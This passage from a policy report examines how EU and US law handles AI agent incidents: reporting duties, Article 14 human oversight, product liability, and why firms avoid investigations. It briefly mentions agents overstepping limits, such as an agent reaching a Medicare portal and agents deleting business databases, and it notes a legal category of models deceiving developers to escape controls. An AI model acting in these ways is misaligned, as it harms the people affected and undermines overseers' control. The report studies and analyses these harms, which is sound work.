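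None of these deadlines limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. At the Medicare portal, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented what its agent had done. A reporting duty that begins when a company becomes aware of an incident can shorten the wait for a warning, but it gives the company no extra reason to look for incidents.

Article 73 also protects evidence. A developer must tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. It can still switch the system off, but it must notify them before rewriting the hiring agent's instructions to see whether the fault disappears.

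### What the EU postponed

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 12, 14 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, so the unofficial guide artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists 2 August 2026 as the date Article 73 takes effect.

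Probably no one can enforce that article against the hiring agent's developer yet. The reporting duty applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The duty therefore probably exists in law but has no systems to apply to until December 2027. The amending regulation doesn't settle the point explicitly, so a cautious developer might still prepare reports.

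A developer that lawfully puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Public authorities' systems must still comply by 2 August 2030, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The exemption suits a machine that stays the same for ten years much better than an agent. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change, most agents would lose the exemption quickly, but developers would also have a reason to postpone improvements.

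Separate duties already apply to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers that lack some of the information must still meet the deadline, reporting what they know and noting what they don't. The Commission's AI Office has enforced these duties mainly by talking with companies and expects to use its formal powers only when talks are insufficient, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

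### Does oversight mean checking every action?

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Lawyers and engineers can read this as a duty either to check each action or to make sure somebody can step in.

The text mostly supports the second reading. In the version published by the European Commission, overseers must be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. A person can have these powers to intervene without approving every step. The measures must also match the system's risks and autonomy, which would make little sense if every system needed the same check. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is the only use for which the article requires at least two people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it. If lawmakers had wanted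 a person to confirm every output of every high-risk system, they would probably have written a similar rule for the other systems.

In *Article 14 at runtime*, Sirkkavaara (2026) defends the stricter reading on a Commission discussion forum. An agent may have permission to read, export and delete data, and each action may look harmless, but the sequence can amount to theft. Testing the model before deployment won't reveal that sequence. Sirkkavaara concludes that oversight of an agent has to produce a recorded decision for every consequential action. He promotes his own software for doing this, so he has an interest in the stricter reading.

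Remy Wehrung replied that somebody should first explain why the agent had all three permissions. He compared clearing every action in advance to supervising a bank by reading every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara answered that banks score every transaction automatically and send only a small share to people for review. Their positions were closer than they first appeared, because neither wanted a person to approve everything.

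Whether an overseer can still prevent the harm matters more than the number of actions. Suppose the hiring agent e-mails 600 rejections overnight. A manager who presses "stop" at 9 a.m. prevents the next rejection but can't take back the 600. If the system held the e-mails until noon, the manager could examine a sample and cancel the batch without reading every application. When an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, an overseer has little chance to intervene unless the deletion is held first. So Article 14 probably doesn't require a check on every action, but effective oversight of fast and irreversible ones may be impossible without a check beforehand.

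Shi and DiFranzo reach a similar position without relying on the Act. They would focus human attention on actions that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain, or likely to affect someone other than the user.

Singapore's guidance is more specific about agents. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agentic AI. It advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, such as an irreversible or high-stakes one. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. A company following this advice would check some actions before execution and monitor others continuously. The framework is voluntary, and Singapore doesn't penalise companies merely for ignoring it.

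Existing EU data protection law also generally lets people ask for a human to review a decision that a company made entirely by computer, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that companies draw on this law when planning oversight. A review would help a rejected applicant who asks for one, but it comes after the decision.

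### Defective software and missing evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controls the product, such as through updates. This matters for agents because a model update can introduce a fault into a product that worked well when it was sold. The rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write them into national law.

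Victims of AI systems often lack the information to prove their case, so the directive gives courts ways to help them. Suppose an agent switches off a family's heating during a frost, and the pipes burst. Once the family shows its claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. The order must be proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.

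If the manufacturer fails to disclose the logs, the court must presume that the agent was defective. It must also presume this if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

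The directive doesn't cover much of the harm that agents cause. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. The retailer's sellers couldn't use it to recover their $50 deductions, because those are purely financial losses. A company like PocketOS couldn't use it for its deleted business databases either. These victims would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law.

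### Frontier developers in the United States

California's SB 53 defines frontier developers as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

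New York's RAISE Act will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours after a large frontier developer determines that an incident has occurred. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit could find failures that a developer hadn't noticed and so couldn't report.

State reporting rules like these would have done little for Australia's Medicare portal. Nobody was injured, so the breach might not have counted as a critical incident. Even if it had, OpenAI would have reported it to American state officials, but only Services Australia could fix the portal. A duty to notify the owner of an affected system would be more useful in such cases.

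Two California bills address AI auditors. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have state-approved private organisations certify AI systems, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register might make it harder for lenient auditors to keep finding clients. Legal protection based on a certificate is riskier, because a developer could change its system soon after the audit.

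The White House accord of September 2026 covers six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty to keep those promises. If a company broke them, customers or investors might still bring an ordinary lawsuit claiming it had misled them, but only after the fact.

### Who answers when a control fails

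Suppose the retailer rents a pre-execution check from a software supplier, and a faulty update lets wrong refunds through for a weekend. The sellers would normally claim against the retailer, because it took the money from their payouts. The retailer could then try to recover its loss from the supplier, but software contracts often cap such claims, sometimes at a year's fees. If the retailer pays $6,000 a year for the check and loses $33,500, that cap would leave it $27,500 short.

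Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a consumer injured by a defective agent may have a claim against the manufacturer of a faulty component as well as the manufacturer of the whole product. A supplier whose control is built into the agent may therefore have to compensate the consumer. A deployer that only uses the agent usually isn't a manufacturer under these rules, though it can become one by substantially modifying the product.

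Blaming the agent doesn't free a company from liability. Air Canada remained liable for what its chatbot told a passenger. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether they were careless or whether their system caused the loss.

The employee who clicked "approve" is often the easiest person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this role to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, one of Elish's cases, operators took much of the blame for failures that the control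 room's design had helped to cause.

A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The driver was careless, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

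An employer is usually liable for what its staff do carelessly at work, so the retailer would pay for a bad approval even if it disciplined the employee. But blaming the employee may seem to settle the matter, even though the next reviewer would probably tire of the requests just as Anthropic's testers did. Article 26 takes a better approach by making the deployer responsible for its overseers' training, authority and support. It would be fair to blame a reviewer who approved the action despite having the relevant facts, enough time and the power to refuse.

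People outside the company often have no way to challenge an agent's actions. Only one of the 63 public documents in Shi and DiFranzo's sample clearly described how users or affected people could do so. An operator could therefore have a complete record of an action while the person harmed by it had no reference number to quote or office to write to.

### Why a firm may prefer not to investigate

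The records that help a company understand a failure can also help someone sue it. If the retailer's engineers write that managers ignored three warnings about the returns policy, the sellers' lawyers will want that document. The retailer may then prefer a short investigation by lawyers to a thorough one by engineers.

Cyber incidents provide the best evidence of this. After a breach that exposed the data of about 100 million Americans, Capital One hired the security firm Mandiant through its lawyers to investigate. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report. The court reasoned that Capital One would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons even without the lawsuit. The bank had also shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Organisations learn from a report by sharing it widely, but other companies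 could conclude from this case that doing so makes the report harder to withhold in a lawsuit.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyber incidents for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often limited who could see investigators' findings, told investigators not to recommend improvements, and sometimes asked them not to write a report. As a result, the staff who have to fix a weakness may never receive a written explanation of it, though interviews can't show how many later breaches these restrictions caused.

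AI agents could make the conflict worse, since the logs may be the only way to find out why an agent acted as it did. Under the Product Liability Directive, though, a manufacturer that withholds evidence after a court order faces a presumption that its product was defective, so hiding a log could cost more than disclosing it. The pressure to disclose is much weaker when the company never carried out an analysis, because a court can't order it to hand over a report that doesn't exist.

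The disclosure rules that Trout and colleagues want for severe AI incidents would resemble the US rules for cyber incidents at public companies. Those companies must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and they may not unreasonably delay that decision. Without the second requirement, a company could put off disclosure by taking longer to decide. New York's 72-hour rule could have this weakness.

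The US standards agency NIST would run the proposed anonymous database for less serious incidents, which is modelled on a reporting system for pilots. NASA runs the pilots' system, although another agency regulates aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A retailer might report a near miss more readily to an agency like NIST than to one that could fine it.

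If insurers required a structured report before paying a large claim, the retailer would have a financial reason to investigate properly. But the sellers' lawyers may later obtain a report given to an insurer, so the retailer might word it carefully and include little in it.

US law deals with this problem in accident investigations by separating facts from conclusions. Lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the cause of an accident in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI agents could give victims the logs, the returns policy and the record of approvals, while protecting the analysis companies share with a safety database. Victims would lose some useful evidence but keep the facts they need to prove their case, and engineers could write down what went wrong with less fear of being quoted in court.
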